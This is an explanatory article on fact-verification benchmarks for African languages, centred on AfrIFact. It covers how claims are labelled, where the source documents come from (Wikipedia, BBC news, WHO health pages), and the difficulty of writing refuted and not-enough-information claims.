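# Fact-verification benchmarks for African languages as tests of language-model factuality

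## What is a fact-verification benchmark, and why build one for African languages?

Fact verification means checking a claim against a written source. A fact-verification benchmark is a fixed set of such checks that researchers use to test language models. Each item pairs a one-sentence claim with a document, and people who have read both record whether the document supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Researchers then ask a model the same question and count how often its answer matches the recorded one. Most of these benchmarks are in English, and until 2026 almost none covered an African language.

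This invented passage illustrates the labels: "The Dutsen clinic opened in 2014 with twelve beds. Its nurses vaccinate children against measles every Tuesday." The claim "The Dutsen clinic had twelve beds when it opened" is labeled SUPPORTS. With "forty" in place of "twelve", the label would be REFUTES. With "two doctors" in place of "twelve beds", it would be NOT_ENOUGH_INFORMATION (NEI), because the passage doesn't mention doctors. The label would still be NEI even if a reader thought a clinic of that size probably had two doctors.

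The label describes how the passage bears on the claim, not whether the claim is true. If the passage is wrong and the clinic really opened with ten beds, the claim about twelve beds is false, but the correct label is still SUPPORTS. The claim about two doctors could be true and would still be labeled NEI. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare a claim with a passage, but not that it would give users correct facts about clinics without one.

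### Three steps and their origin

Outside a test, the checker has to find the right passage itself. *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) describes automated fact-checking as three steps. The system searches a collection for documents related to the claim, picks out the sentences that could settle it, and labels the claim based on those sentences. The sentences that settle a claim are called its evidence span. In the clinic example, the system has to find the Dutsen page among thousands of others, choose its first sentence over its second, and compare two numbers.

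Both the labels and this sequence come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 English claims. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. They then altered each claim in up to six ways: paraphrasing it, negating it, replacing a person, thing or relation with a similar or a dissimilar one, or making the claim more general or more specific. Some changes kept the meaning, and others reversed it or took it beyond anything in Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim and marked the evidence. About one claim in six required combining evidence from several sentences. For instance, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page on the riots and another on Los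 Angeles County.

Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels TRUE and FALSE because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also set a strict standard for refutation. They told annotators to choose "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. Many people would say that the sentence refutes the claim, but a person can hold two citizenships, and annotators were not to rely on their own knowledge of the singer.

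Their first system shows why it helps to test each step separately. It labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, where guessing would give about 33%. When the team also required correct evidence for every supported or refuted claim, the figure fell to 31.87%. The main weakness was the search for evidence, which found nothing correct in 58% of a sample of 961 wrong answers. When given the right sentences, the same classifier reached 80.82% on the development set, the portion of the data that researchers use for tuning. These 2018 results don't show what current models can do, but a benchmark that reports only the final label can still hide a failure of search.

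The other predecessor is *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023). It argues that claims written from Wikipedia for a dataset, as FEVER's were, are unlike the claims journalists check, and that false claims made by altering true sentences are a particular weakness. *AVeriTeC* instead uses 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. For each claim, an annotator broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from the web, using a search tool restricted to pages older than the claim. A second annotator saw only the claim and those questions and answers, and gave an independent verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the team discarded the claim.

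Real claims also required a fourth label, conflicting evidence or cherry-picking, for cases where sources disagree and for statements that are technically true but mislead by what they omit. Annotators agreed less on AVeriTeC than on FEVER, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.68. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when annotators always agree. The comparison is rough because the two annotation tasks differ in more than the origin of the claims.

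Using real claims also made AVeriTeC's labels uneven. Journalists mostly choose claims they suspect are false, and 61% of the development claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on this set and reports 75.2% for the best one. GPT-4o, working from memory with no evidence, scored 53.2%, which is lower than always answering "refuted". FEVER's test set has equal numbers of all three labels, so giving the same answer every time would score only a third.

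### What "low-resource" means

Building FEVER required a large encyclopedia, and building AVeriTeC required thousands of published fact-checks. Most African languages have neither. Researchers call these languages low-resource, meaning that little digital text or labelled data exists in them, however many people speak them. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term can refer to several shortages. A language may lack plain text, examples labelled for a particular task, or auxiliary data that could make up for missing labels. It may also have plenty of one of these and little of another.

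*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports how much plain text the ten African languages in its benchmark have in MADLAD, a large multilingual web corpus.

| Language | Region | Speakers (millions) | Text in MADLAD (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | East and Central Africa | 71–106 | 2,400 |
| Hausa | West Africa | 77 | 630 |
| Amharic | East Africa | 57 | 509 |
| Shona | Southern Africa | 11 | 266 |
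| isiZulu | Southern Africa | 27 | 257 |
| Igbo | West Africa | 31 | 251 |
| Yoruba | West Africa | 46 | 239 |
| Oromo | East Africa | 37 | 88 |
| Twi | West Africa | 9 | 25 |
| Wolof | West Africa | 5 | 5 |

Hausa has about 77 million speakers and 630 MB of text. Wolof has about 5 million speakers and 5 MB of text, or perhaps ten novels' worth. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict the amount of text. Oromo, for example, has more than three times as many speakers as Shona but a third as much text. Among the ten languages, Swahili has nearly 500 times as much text as Wolof, so an average over "African languages" can hide large differences between them.

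The Wolof figure may understate the problem. Mbaye and colleagues report that more than 80% of Senegal's roughly 18.5 million people speak Wolof as a first or second language, so the 5 million presumably covers only first-language speakers. They attribute part of the shortage of Wolof text to schooling, since French is the official language and has long been the language of education. Few people follow the official Wolof spelling, so the Wolof on social media is inconsistent. Some Wolof is also written in Ajami, an Arabic-based script used mainly in religious contexts and traditional medicine, while the Latin script dominates online.

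FEVER was built from Wikipedia, which also has few articles in Nigerian languages. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) found that these languages have between ten and a thousand times fewer Wikipedia articles than high-resource languages with as many speakers. A similar benchmark in Igbo or Yoruba would therefore have far fewer pages to draw on.

### What earlier multilingual benchmarks left out

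Researchers had already built fact-verification datasets in languages other than English, but rarely in African languages. In their survey of earlier datasets, Azime and colleagues count no native African language in X-FACT or XFEVER, and one, Amharic, in Poly-FEVER. The three datasets left out most or all African languages for different reasons.

*X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) collects 31,189 claims in 25 languages from 85 websites run by professional fact-checkers, and maps each site's ratings onto seven labels ranging from true to false. The languages include Arabic, French and Portuguese, which are widely used in Africa, but none of sub-Saharan origin. The method only works for languages in which fact-checkers already publish many claims with ratings. *X-FACT* excludes sites with fewer than 60 usable examples and sites where a single rating made up more than 80% of the data.

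Its labels also differ from FEVER's in that they record a journalist's verdict on the claim rather than the claim's relation to a particular text. The results reflect this difference. A model that read only the claim scored 38.2 out of 100, and one that also read search results scored 38.9. Much of what the models learned seems to have come from the wording of the claims. No model scored above 16.7 on languages absent from the training data. The models are old, but *SEEK* (2026) still uses X-FACT to evaluate a new fact-checking method.

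XFEVER avoids the need for local fact-checkers by translating an English benchmark, FEVER. Chang and colleagues reasoned that "facts are facts regardless of languages", so if a sentence refutes a claim in English, an accurate translation of the sentence must refute an accurate translation of the claim. They translated FEVER's claims and evidence with DeepL, a machine translation service, and kept the English labels. As a check, professional translators translated a further sample of 600 pairs. The data are parallel, meaning that every language has the same items, so a lower score in one language cannot come from harder questions. But XFEVER covers only English, Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and no African languages.

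*Poly-FEVER* does include an African language, Amharic, and it shows how much meaning translation can lose. Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2025) used Google Cloud Translation to translate 77,973 English claims from FEVER and two smaller scientific collections into ten other languages, at a cost of $2,644. They chose this service after coauthors compared samples from several tools in two languages. To check quality, they had a GPT model grade 5% of the data without human reference translations. Amharic scored lowest of the ten languages, at 88.9 out of 100, compared with 93.0 for Korean.

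An average of 88.9 would be respectable for many purposes, but it doesn't show how often a translation error reversed the correct answer to a claim. One lost negation or wrong number can do that even when the rest of the sentence is translated correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also dropped every claim that FEVER's annotators had marked as lacking information, and labeled the rest true or false. In their main test, they give the model no document, so it must classify each claim from what it learned in training. This makes it a closed-book test and no longer a test of reading. The claims still reflect what annotators found on popular English Wikipedia pages in 2017. When the team sorted them by subject, the 22 topics included American football, equestrian sport and motor racing. GPT-3.5 got 65.89% right in English and 47.53% in Amharic, slightly worse than random guessing. The design can't show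 whether the translation was at fault, the model's Amharic was weak, or the model had learned the facts only in connection with English words.

This is the best argument for building new benchmarks instead of translating old ones again. A developer who wants to know whether a model can check a health rumour in Hausa needs well-written Hausa sentences about things Hausa speakers might want to check, with labels that a Hausa reader has confirmed. Azime and colleagues chose health, culture and news for AfrIFact partly because misinformation in those areas is common and harmful. Translation still produces parallel items, which are the only kind that allow a clean comparison between languages, and none of the newer projects gives it up entirely.

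Three benchmarks from 2026 approach the problem differently. AfrIFact, from April, by Azime and colleagues, has about 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English, and tests all three steps, from finding a document to labelling the claim. Multi-Hall-SA, by Ralethe and Buys, uses South African government service pages in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho to test whether models can tell factual statements from versions in which a detail has changed. NaijaFacts, by Afolabi and colleagues, has 100 questions about official statistics, in English and four Nigerian languages, and supplies no document. Each question is asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States.

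## Which documents can the claims be drawn from?

Claims in Hausa or Twi have to be drawn from documents in those languages, and there are few to choose from. The documents should cover things that speakers of the language might want to check, in sentences clear enough for readers to agree on their meaning. If the benchmark will be used to compare scores across languages, the documents in each language should also be equally difficult, and ideally identical in content. Wikipedia, news and health advice each meet some of these requirements, and Azime and colleagues used all three for AfrIFact. Other benchmark builders have used government web pages and official statistics.

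Because a label records only how a passage relates to a claim, the documents must be clear but don't have to be accurate. A passage translated so badly that two native speakers disagree about its meaning can't be the basis for a sound test item. Factual errors do matter when someone uses the benchmark to judge what a model knows, or reuses the documents as a reference collection.

### Wikipedia articles

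FEVER started from about 50,000 popular English Wikipedia pages. For AfrIFact, Azime and colleagues hand-picked Wikipedia articles in each language about local political leaders, food, regions, languages, historical events, sport, religion, currencies and tourism. They collected 200 documents per language, adding news stories where Wikipedia had too little on local culture. Annotators then skipped documents that were missing information or had too weak a connection to the region. The finished culture-and-news part has 810 claims in almost every language. At the planned six claims per document, that corresponds to 135 documents, so about a third of the 200 seem to have been dropped.

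Picking by hand made the documents more relevant and avoided a lot of unusable text. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) audited every edition except the English one, measuring how much of each would be removed by the usual steps for cleaning text scraped from the web. They deleted characters from any script that the language doesn't officially use, and then articles whose text exactly matched another article's. Finally, they searched for near-duplicates with MinHash, which breaks articles into fragments and estimates how many of them two articles share. They dropped an article if the shared fragments made up more than 85% of all the distinct fragments in the pair, so two articles of 100 fragments each would have to share at least 92.

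These steps removed 29% of all articles but only 12% of all characters, so the deleted articles were mostly short. Nearly all of them were near-duplicates, except in the Yoruba edition, where the search for exact copies alone removed almost 60% of the 33,819 articles. Many of these contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". Teach You Backwards' *Why Wikipedia Cannot Solve NMT* describes another common type of page in that edition, which names an asteroid. Neither kind of page would help anyone write a claim that a Yoruba speaker might want to check.

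Tatariya and colleagues tested whether the deleted text had any value by training small language models on the full and cleaned editions. When sorting Yoruba news by topic, the model trained on the cleaned edition scored 0.86 and the model trained on the full edition scored 0.84. A third model, trained on a random sample of the full edition the same size as the cleaned one, scored 0.82. The differences are small, but they suggest that cleaning removed little useful text from the Yoruba edition.

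The team then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text remained after cleaning, with tier 1 losing the least. They also measured median article length. Their figures for AfrIFact's ten African languages show how uneven the editions are.

| Language | Quality tier | Median article length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 1 | 310 |
| Hausa | 1 | 182.5 |
| Oromo | 1 | 75.5 |
| Wolof | 1 | 63 |
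| Shona | 1 | – |
| Twi | 1 (listed), 3 or 4 (text) | – |
| Swahili | 2 | 62 |
| Amharic | 2 | 27 |
| isiZulu | 2 | 16 |
| Yoruba | 3 | 10 |

The median Igbo article is almost as long as the median German one, at 317 words. The median isiZulu article is shorter than the invented two-sentence passage about the Dutsen clinic, which has 17 words. At least half the articles in the Yoruba edition have ten words or fewer, too few for anyone to write six separate claims from one article. The entry for Twi reflects an inconsistency in the paper by Tatariya and colleagues, who put it in tier 1 in their full list but describe it in their text as one of the editions with serious quality problems.

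A place in tier 1 doesn't show that people wrote the articles, because this kind of cleaning catches copies and foreign scripts, and a machine-translated article can be long, unique and in the right script. In the Assamese edition, the script filter caught a page on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from English. The filter would have missed the same page in the Hausa edition, because Hausa and English both use the Latin alphabet, as do nine of AfrIFact's ten African languages. Tatariya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and write that machine translation is hard to detect without human readers.

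MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) opens with Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and began by deleting almost everything in it. Volunteers working on Wikipedia in four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know these editions well, but their figure is an estimate, and nobody seems to have measured the share systematically. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 622,000 words of Hausa Wikipedia text but did not check any of its sources for machine translation.

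Older kinds of automation have also filled some editions. Reeves and Simperl (2025), in *Machines in the Margins*, note that one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. An article count is therefore a poor measure of how much material a benchmark builder can use.

Newer translation tools can change an article's content as well as its style. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes translated articles with swapped sources, unsourced sentences and whole paragraphs based on unrelated material. Wikipedia editors responded by restricting a number of paid translators. A false sentence in a translated article wouldn't make an AfrIFact label wrong, for the reason given above, but poor language is a bigger problem. Tatariya and colleagues cite earlier research which found that non-native speakers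 appeared to have written the Yoruba and Twi editions, and that the text lacked necessary diacritics. In Yoruba, these marks can distinguish words such as *ọkọ* ("husband") and *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle").

Machine translation also weakens the reason for using Wikipedia, because Azime and colleagues wanted native data, meaning documents written in the language itself. A Hausa article on a Nigerian president isn't native if it is an uncorrected machine translation of the English page, even though its subject is local. A language model may also have been trained on the English original. Azime and colleagues had native speakers judge the quality of each document, which should have removed the worst cases, but they describe no separate check for machine translation.

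### News articles

Professional journalists write and edit news, so its language should be more dependable than that of a small Wikipedia edition. AfrIFact's news comes from XL-Sum, a collection that Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) built to train summarization systems. It has just over a million BBC articles in 44 languages, each paired with a summary. BBC articles usually open with the author's summary, a bold paragraph of one or two sentences. Hasan and colleagues' program took this paragraph as the summary and the rest, except the headline, as the article. It rejected a page if the bold paragraph wasn't among the first two paragraphs, or if the remaining text was less than twice as long as the summary.

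XL-Sum includes six of AfrIFact's ten African languages, with 10,005 articles in Swahili, 6,316 in Yoruba, 6,313 in Hausa, 5,738 in Oromo, 5,461 in Amharic and 4,559 in Igbo. It has none in Shona, Twi, Wolof or isiZulu. Azime and colleagues name no other news source, so their documents in those four languages presumably all come from Wikipedia. That makes the languages harder to compare. A model might do better in Igbo than in Twi because it handles Igbo better, or because BBC journalists wrote some of the Igbo documents.

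The articles report on regional events, but a British broadcaster chose which events to cover. Much Hausa news comes from foreign broadcasters. In the inventory by Adjovi and colleagues, the Nigerian newspaper *Leadership* accounts for 487,000 words of Hausa news, and the British, American, German and Chinese international broadcasters together account for 498,000. Smaller languages may have far less news text. The inventory lists no news sites for Fongbe, a language of Benin with about two million speakers, and the only Fongbe news text it includes is in collections of sentences paired with French translations. Most of the Fongbe text on the web was religious, from a site whose terms forbid using its text to train language models.

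Claims could be drawn from XL-Sum's summaries, which are short, factual and already paired with documents, but a summary can contain information that the rest of the article lacks. Hasan and colleagues had evaluators check about 250 pairs in each of ten languages. The evaluators recorded whether the summary conveyed what the article was about, whether it contradicted the article, and whether it contained anything that a reader couldn't infer from the article. In every language, under 0.5% of the summaries contradicted the article, but on average about a third contained extra information, ranging from 25% in Arabic to 43% in Spanish.

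More than three quarters of these cases involved details such as first names, job titles or the full form of an acronym. One summary referred to "President-elect Joe Biden" although the article never gave his first name. Hasan and colleagues counted a summary as having extra information if just one of its two evaluators found some, which pushes the figure up. They also chose the ten languages with the most speakers worldwide, which include none of AfrIFact's African languages, so the estimate may not hold for those.

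Other researchers got a worse result from the same collection in *mFACE* (2022). Human judges rated how far XL-Sum's summaries could be attributed to their articles, and the mean score across languages was 0.31. Summaries written by language models scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on the same measure, probably because journalists draw on what they know about a story, while a model trained to summarise stays closer to the text.

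For a fact-verification benchmark, this extra information would produce wrong labels. Suppose a builder turned 300 summaries into claims and labelled them all SUPPORTS because the BBC had published each summary with its article. By Hasan and colleagues' estimate, about 100 of these claims would contain something the article doesn't settle, so their correct label would be NEI. If we read the *mFACE* score as a share of summaries, the number would be closer to 200. These items would lower the score of a model that checked claims carefully against the article and raise the score of one that filled the gaps from memory.

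AfrIFact seems to have avoided this problem. Azime and colleagues write that they took articles from XL-Sum and filtered them for length and safety, and they don't mention using the summaries. Their annotators wrote claims from sentences in the documents. But XL-Sum's articles lack their headline and opening paragraph, because Hasan and colleagues moved that paragraph into the summary. Azime and colleagues don't say whether they put it back. If they didn't, annotators and models both read news stories without their introductory sentence. The labels could still be right, but the documents would be harder to follow than the full BBC articles.

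The length of the documents is also unclear. Azime and colleagues describe the culture-and-news documents as having more than 400 sentences each, which is hard to believe for the news articles. In the languages that Hasan and colleagues measured, summaries were usually less than a tenth as long as the articles. Since a summary has one or two sentences, a typical article would have a few dozen. Document length affects how to interpret results on finding evidence within a document, because finding the right sentence among 30 is much easier than among 400.

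### Health documents

For health, Azime and colleagues used translations from AFRIDOC-MT, a collection designed to test machine translation of whole documents, citing a lack of structured documents written in the African languages themselves. For this collection, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) took 334 English health articles, about 10,000 sentences, from the World Health Organization (WHO) website and had people translate them into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu. The main earlier collection of this kind, TICO-19, has only 30 documents, all related to COVID-19.

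Each language had four expert translators, who received $1,250 for 2,500 sentences. They first attended a workshop on creating terminology, since medical terms may have no settled equivalent in the target language. They could see the whole document but translated one sentence at a time, which keeps the versions aligned. A benchmark builder who marks an evidence span in the English text can therefore find the matching sentences in every other language.

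Azime and colleagues kept 93 of the 334 documents. They write that they applied three criteria but name only two, cultural relevance and lasting validity. They used the second to exclude short-term reports and similar material. A bulletin on a country's monthly cholera cases is out of date within weeks, while a page on how cholera spreads can stay correct for years. The label of a claim based on the bulletin would stay correct because the passage doesn't change, but a model with newer information might wrongly reject the claim, and a reader who took the document as current advice would be misled. Azime and colleagues describe no such rule for the culture-and-news documents, although news stories and pages on political leaders also go out of date quickly.

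The 93 documents have 2,600 sentences. Expert translators then translated them into the other five languages, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof, which gives parallel data in ten African languages and English. At AFRIDOC-MT's rate, translating the 93 documents would cost $1,300 per language, compared with about $5,000 for all 334.

The WHO writes for readers everywhere, which limits how local these documents can be. Choosing articles about diseases that are common in Africa doesn't add the local names of illnesses, the remedies people use at home or the rumours that circulate in a particular town. Texts with the same content can also differ in sentence length across languages. In AFRIDOC-MT's health articles, the average sentence has 21.6 words in English, 28.1 in Hausa and 16.7 in isiZulu.

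### Native or parallel documents

AfrIFact's health part has the same 848 claims in all eleven languages, so if a model labels 700 of them correctly in English and 500 in Wolof, the gap must come from the model's Wolof or from the translation. In the culture-and-news part, each language has its own documents, claims and annotators, so a gap of the same size could come from any of these. This also applies to comparisons with English, whose culture-and-news documents differ from those in the African languages.

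The advantage of the native documents is that they cover foods, currencies and politicians that an international health agency would have no reason to mention. They should also be closer to the language people actually write, except where a machine translated them. To find out whether a model is worse in Wolof than in English, a developer can compare its health scores in the two languages. The Wolof culture scores can't be compared directly with those in any other language, but a developer can learn more from them about whether the model can check a claim about Senegalese politics.

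Azime and colleagues used parallel documents for health and native documents for culture and news, so the two parts differ in more than subject. If a model does better on culture and news, the subject may be easier, or the model may handle untranslated text better. Separating these explanations would require health documents originally written in African languages, or cultural documents translated between those languages.

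The second option would be affordable at 50 cents a sentence, but it would lose some local relevance. Translating an article on an Igbo festival into the other nine languages would give parallel data on a cultural subject, but the subject would be local only to Igbo readers. A Shona speaker would have little more reason to check claims about an Igbo festival than about an English one.

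## How do annotators turn documents into labelled claims?

To make a test item, annotators write a claim about a document, then label the claim and mark its evidence span. In AfrIFact, by Azime and colleagues, claims about culture and news documents were first written in each of the languages, while claims about health documents were all first written in English.

### Two routes to a claim

For each culture-and-news document, native speakers wrote six claims in the document's language, two for each label, and marked the evidence span. They translated no claims at this stage, and they could skip documents they found unsuitable without penalty.

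For each health document, GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, first proposed questions in English. Annotators then wrote about nine English claims, three for each label. Azime and colleagues adapted this use of questions from AVeriTeC, where Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators use questions to gather evidence about an existing claim. AfrIFact's annotators had no claim yet, so the questions could only suggest subjects. A page on cholera might lead to "How does cholera spread?", and an annotator could turn a correct answer into a SUPPORTS claim and a wrong one into a REFUTES claim. Working from questions probably produces more useful claims than rewording one sentence after another. The model's English questions also had some influence on what the Hausa and Twi claims were about.

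Annotators also labelled the health claims and marked their evidence in English. Human translators then translated the 848 claims into ten languages, producing 8,480 translated claims. Annotators did not have to mark the evidence again because the translated documents matched the English ones sentence by sentence. This only works if the English text is split into sentences correctly. Alabi and colleagues had split the articles with a program, then asked a linguist and a professional translator to check and correct the splits.

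Azime and colleagues chose English partly because new annotators found the task easier to understand that way, and partly because copying the evidence saved a lot of work. The disadvantage is that if an annotator mislabels an English health claim, the label is wrong in all eleven languages, whereas a mistake in a Shona culture claim affects only the Shona data.

### The rules for a claim

AfrIFact's written guide is a shortened version of FEVER's, and the longer guidelines by Thorne and colleagues explain many of its rules. A claim is a single sentence about one entity, such as a person, a place or a disease. It must name the entity, because a reader who sees only the claim can't know who "she" is. It must not use phrases such as "may be" or "it is reported", which make a statement almost impossible to refute. The guide also warns against "many", "several" and "popular", since two careful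 readers can disagree about whether twelve clinics are many. Even with such rules, FEVER's labellers flagged 6.63% of claims as too vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered", which gives no time or place.

A claim needs a date if the fact can change. *CHEF* (2022), which describes a Chinese fact-checking dataset, gives the example of a claim that swine fever is causing a dramatic rise in the price of pork. This was true in 2020 and false in 2021. Claims about who leads a country or a football team can also become false. FEVER's annotators labelled "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" as supported, although he had died in 2012, and "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" as refuted.

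Annotators don't treat lists as complete. A page that describes someone as an actor doesn't refute the claim that she is also a lawyer, and a list of her films doesn't show that she appeared in no others.

The guide treats labelling as a separate task. The labeller reads the claim and the candidate sentences, combines sentences if one isn't enough, and selects the smallest set that shows whether the claim is true. The labeller then imagines having only those sentences. If they don't show that the claim is true or false, the labeller marks it "not enough information" (NEI).

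AfrIFact's test is strict. Thorne and colleagues asked whether the selected sentences gave "strong reason to believe" the claim, which leaves some room for probability, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues left more room. In one of their examples, a claim says that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence puts the figure at 33% on 31 January. They allow an annotator to reason that such a large rise in one day is unlikely. Under AfrIFact's test, the claim should probably be labelled NEI, because the evidence doesn't give the figure for 1 February.

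Some of the guide's instructions suit Wikipedia better than AfrIFact's other sources. It tells labellers to skip a claim they can't verify from Wikipedia, although the health claims come from WHO pages. It also tells writers to use a "dictionary". In FEVER, this listed the terms linked from the source sentence with the first sentence of each linked page, which let writers make claims that required a second page. News and health articles presumably had no such list.

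### One passage, three claims

This invented passage has four numbered sentences:

> (1) Kofa Market opened in 1962 beside the river. (2) Traders sell dried fish, millet and cloth there every Thursday. (3) In 2019 a fire destroyed 40 stalls at Kofa Market. (4) The town council rebuilt them the following year with metal roofs.

An annotator might write these claims:

| Claim | Label | Evidence span |
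|---|---|---|
| The town council rebuilt 40 stalls at Kofa Market in 2020. | SUPPORTS | Sentences 3 and 4 |
| Every stall at Kofa Market survived the fire of 2019. | REFUTES | Sentence 3 |
| The 2019 fire at Kofa Market started in a cloth stall. | NEI | None |

A reader needs two sentences to confirm the first claim, because sentence 4 omits both what the council rebuilt and the year.

The second claim was harder to write than it looks. Adding "not" is a quicker way to write a REFUTES claim, as in "Kofa Market did not open in 1962", and the label would be correct. But if most negated claims in a benchmark are labelled REFUTES, a model can guess the label from the negation without reading the document.

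Another quick method is to swap a detail, but annotators can easily mislabel the resulting claim. "Traders sell salt at Kofa Market" is NEI rather than false, because sentence 2 isn't a complete list of goods. "Traders sell cloth at Kofa Market every Friday" is also NEI, since the market may also open on Fridays. Under FEVER's guidelines, someone who won five Academy Awards also won three. An annotator who applies the same reasoning to a fire that destroyed 40 stalls would label "A fire destroyed 30 stalls at Kofa Market in 2019" as SUPPORTS.

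"Kofa Market opened in 1974" does work, because a market opens only once. Thorne and colleagues make the same point about birthplaces. A different name or date refutes a claim only if there can be just one right answer. A person can have more than one nationality, so evidence of a different one doesn't refute the claim, as in the Shakira example.

### Why refuted claims are hard to write

Most of FEVER's writers had trouble negating a claim without adding "not". Thorne and colleagues responded by giving them many examples, showing all six kinds of alteration on one screen, and highlighting any altered claim that contained "not". The highlighting would need changes for some African languages, such as Swahili and Amharic, where negation is usually part of the verb and a search for a separate word would miss it.

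Other teams have tried specialist writers, instructions and extra rounds of labelling. *Fact or Fiction* (2020) introduced SciFact, a set of scientific claims. An expert in language processing wrote the negated claims and avoided obvious words such as "not". A model that saw only the claims did poorly, which suggests that their wording revealed little about the labels. *DialFact* (2021), a benchmark for checking statements in conversations, used crowd workers and told them to avoid negation words in refuted claims. Other workers then labelled the claims. The team dropped a claim if neither a second nor a third round of labelling matched the writer's intended label, which removed about 7% of the human-written claims.

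Writers also use methods other than negation. An analysis of the human-written claims in *ViFactCheck* (2024), a Vietnamese news benchmark, put negation at 8.16%, replacing words with antonyms at 17.35%, and adding or removing words at 44.21%. A claim could involve more than one of these. "Every stall survived" uses an antonym, since sentence 3 says the fire destroyed some of them. Antonyms can also reveal a claim's label if writers use them mainly for refuted claims.

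The wording that gives away a claim's label also differs between languages. *CHEF* notes that Chinese fact-checkers tend to phrase false claims as rhetorical questions, which a check for negation alone would miss. AfrIFact's writers for culture and news worked in ten African languages as well as English, so checking for such habits would require a speaker of each language. The written guide has no rule against simple negation, though the training may have covered it.

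REFUTES seems to have been the hardest label to write claims for in AfrIFact. Azime and colleagues asked for equal numbers of each label, but the culture-and-news part has 2,721 REFUTES claims, 3,062 SUPPORTS claims and 3,178 NEI claims. The shortage is mostly in Swahili, Shona and Hausa, which have 211 to 213 REFUTES claims each, and isiZulu, which has 225. An equal split would give each language about 270. One likely reason is that writers changed a detail in a claim, thinking the document would then refute it, but labellers decided that the document left the claim open. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Swahili SUPPORTS gained more claims than NEI did.

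### Why NEI claims are hard to write

A "not enough information" (NEI) claim can fail because it has too little to do with the document, or because it is so closely related to it that readers disagree about whether the document settles it.

"The town's mayor trained as a dentist" is certainly NEI for the market passage, but it mentions nothing that the passage is about, so a model could choose NEI just because few of the words match. "The stalls at Kofa Market have metal roofs" is ambiguous. The 40 rebuilt stalls have metal roofs, but the passage doesn't indicate whether there are others, so some readers would choose SUPPORTS and others NEI. The claim about where the fire started avoids both problems, because it concerns an event in the passage but depends on a detail that the passage clearly lacks.

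Annotators often disagree about whether a text contains enough information to judge a claim. *AmbiFC* (2021) pairs English claims with sections of Wikipedia pages and uses "neutral" where AfrIFact uses NEI. Its annotators split between supported and neutral on 20,366 sections, between refuted and neutral on 10,778, and between supported and refuted on 6,248. Some of the difference arises because neutral was the most common label, but annotators still seem to find it harder to decide whether a text settles a claim than which way it does.

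Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured what happens when "not enough information" (NEI) items are too easy. They trained small language models on SciFact, varying only the evidence text paired with the NEI claims. They then tested the models on 54 items for which two annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient.

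| Evidence for NEI claims in training | Share of the 54 items correctly labelled NEI |
|---|---|
| A fixed "no evidence" marker | 0% |
| An unrelated passage | 22% |
| A passage with many of the same words | 69% |

The model trained on unrelated passages labelled 57% of the 54 items SUPPORTS. It had apparently learned to recognise a change of subject, so it tended to choose SUPPORTS when the passage and claim shared a subject. This error is dangerous in a fact-checking tool, because the tool could treat a page that discusses a rumour without settling it as confirmation of the rumour.

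These results concern training, but AfrIFact is mainly a test. Qiu and colleagues also prompted a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, without training it on the task. It labelled 96% of the 54 items correctly, partly because it chose NEI too often in general. If AfrIFact's NEI claims are too easy, the main effect would be to inflate prompted models' scores.

Making the evidence more closely related to the claim also produces more labelling errors. Qiu and colleagues had annotators check 250 items that were supposed to have related but insufficient evidence. In 10.8% of them, the annotators found that the evidence supported or refuted the claim, or that the item was ambiguous or invalid. They usually agreed on whether the evidence was insufficient, but agreed on the kind of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time.

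Some benchmark builders avoid writing claims specifically for the "not enough information" (NEI) label. For *Check-COVID* (2023), annotators first wrote claims that a scientific abstract supported or refuted. To make an NEI item, the team paired one of these claims with a sentence from the same abstract that nobody had chosen as evidence. The sentence is on the right subject and usually shares words with the claim. This method wouldn't work for AfrIFact when a model is given the whole document, because the document would still contain the sentences that settle the claim. Its annotators therefore had to write claims that the entire document neither supports nor refutes, which is harder for a long article than for a single sentence.

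An NEI claim also has no evidence span. Azime and colleagues test models with the document alone and with the document plus the marked span, and their prompts for the second test have a space for the span. If that space is empty only for NEI claims, a model can identify those claims from the empty space alone.

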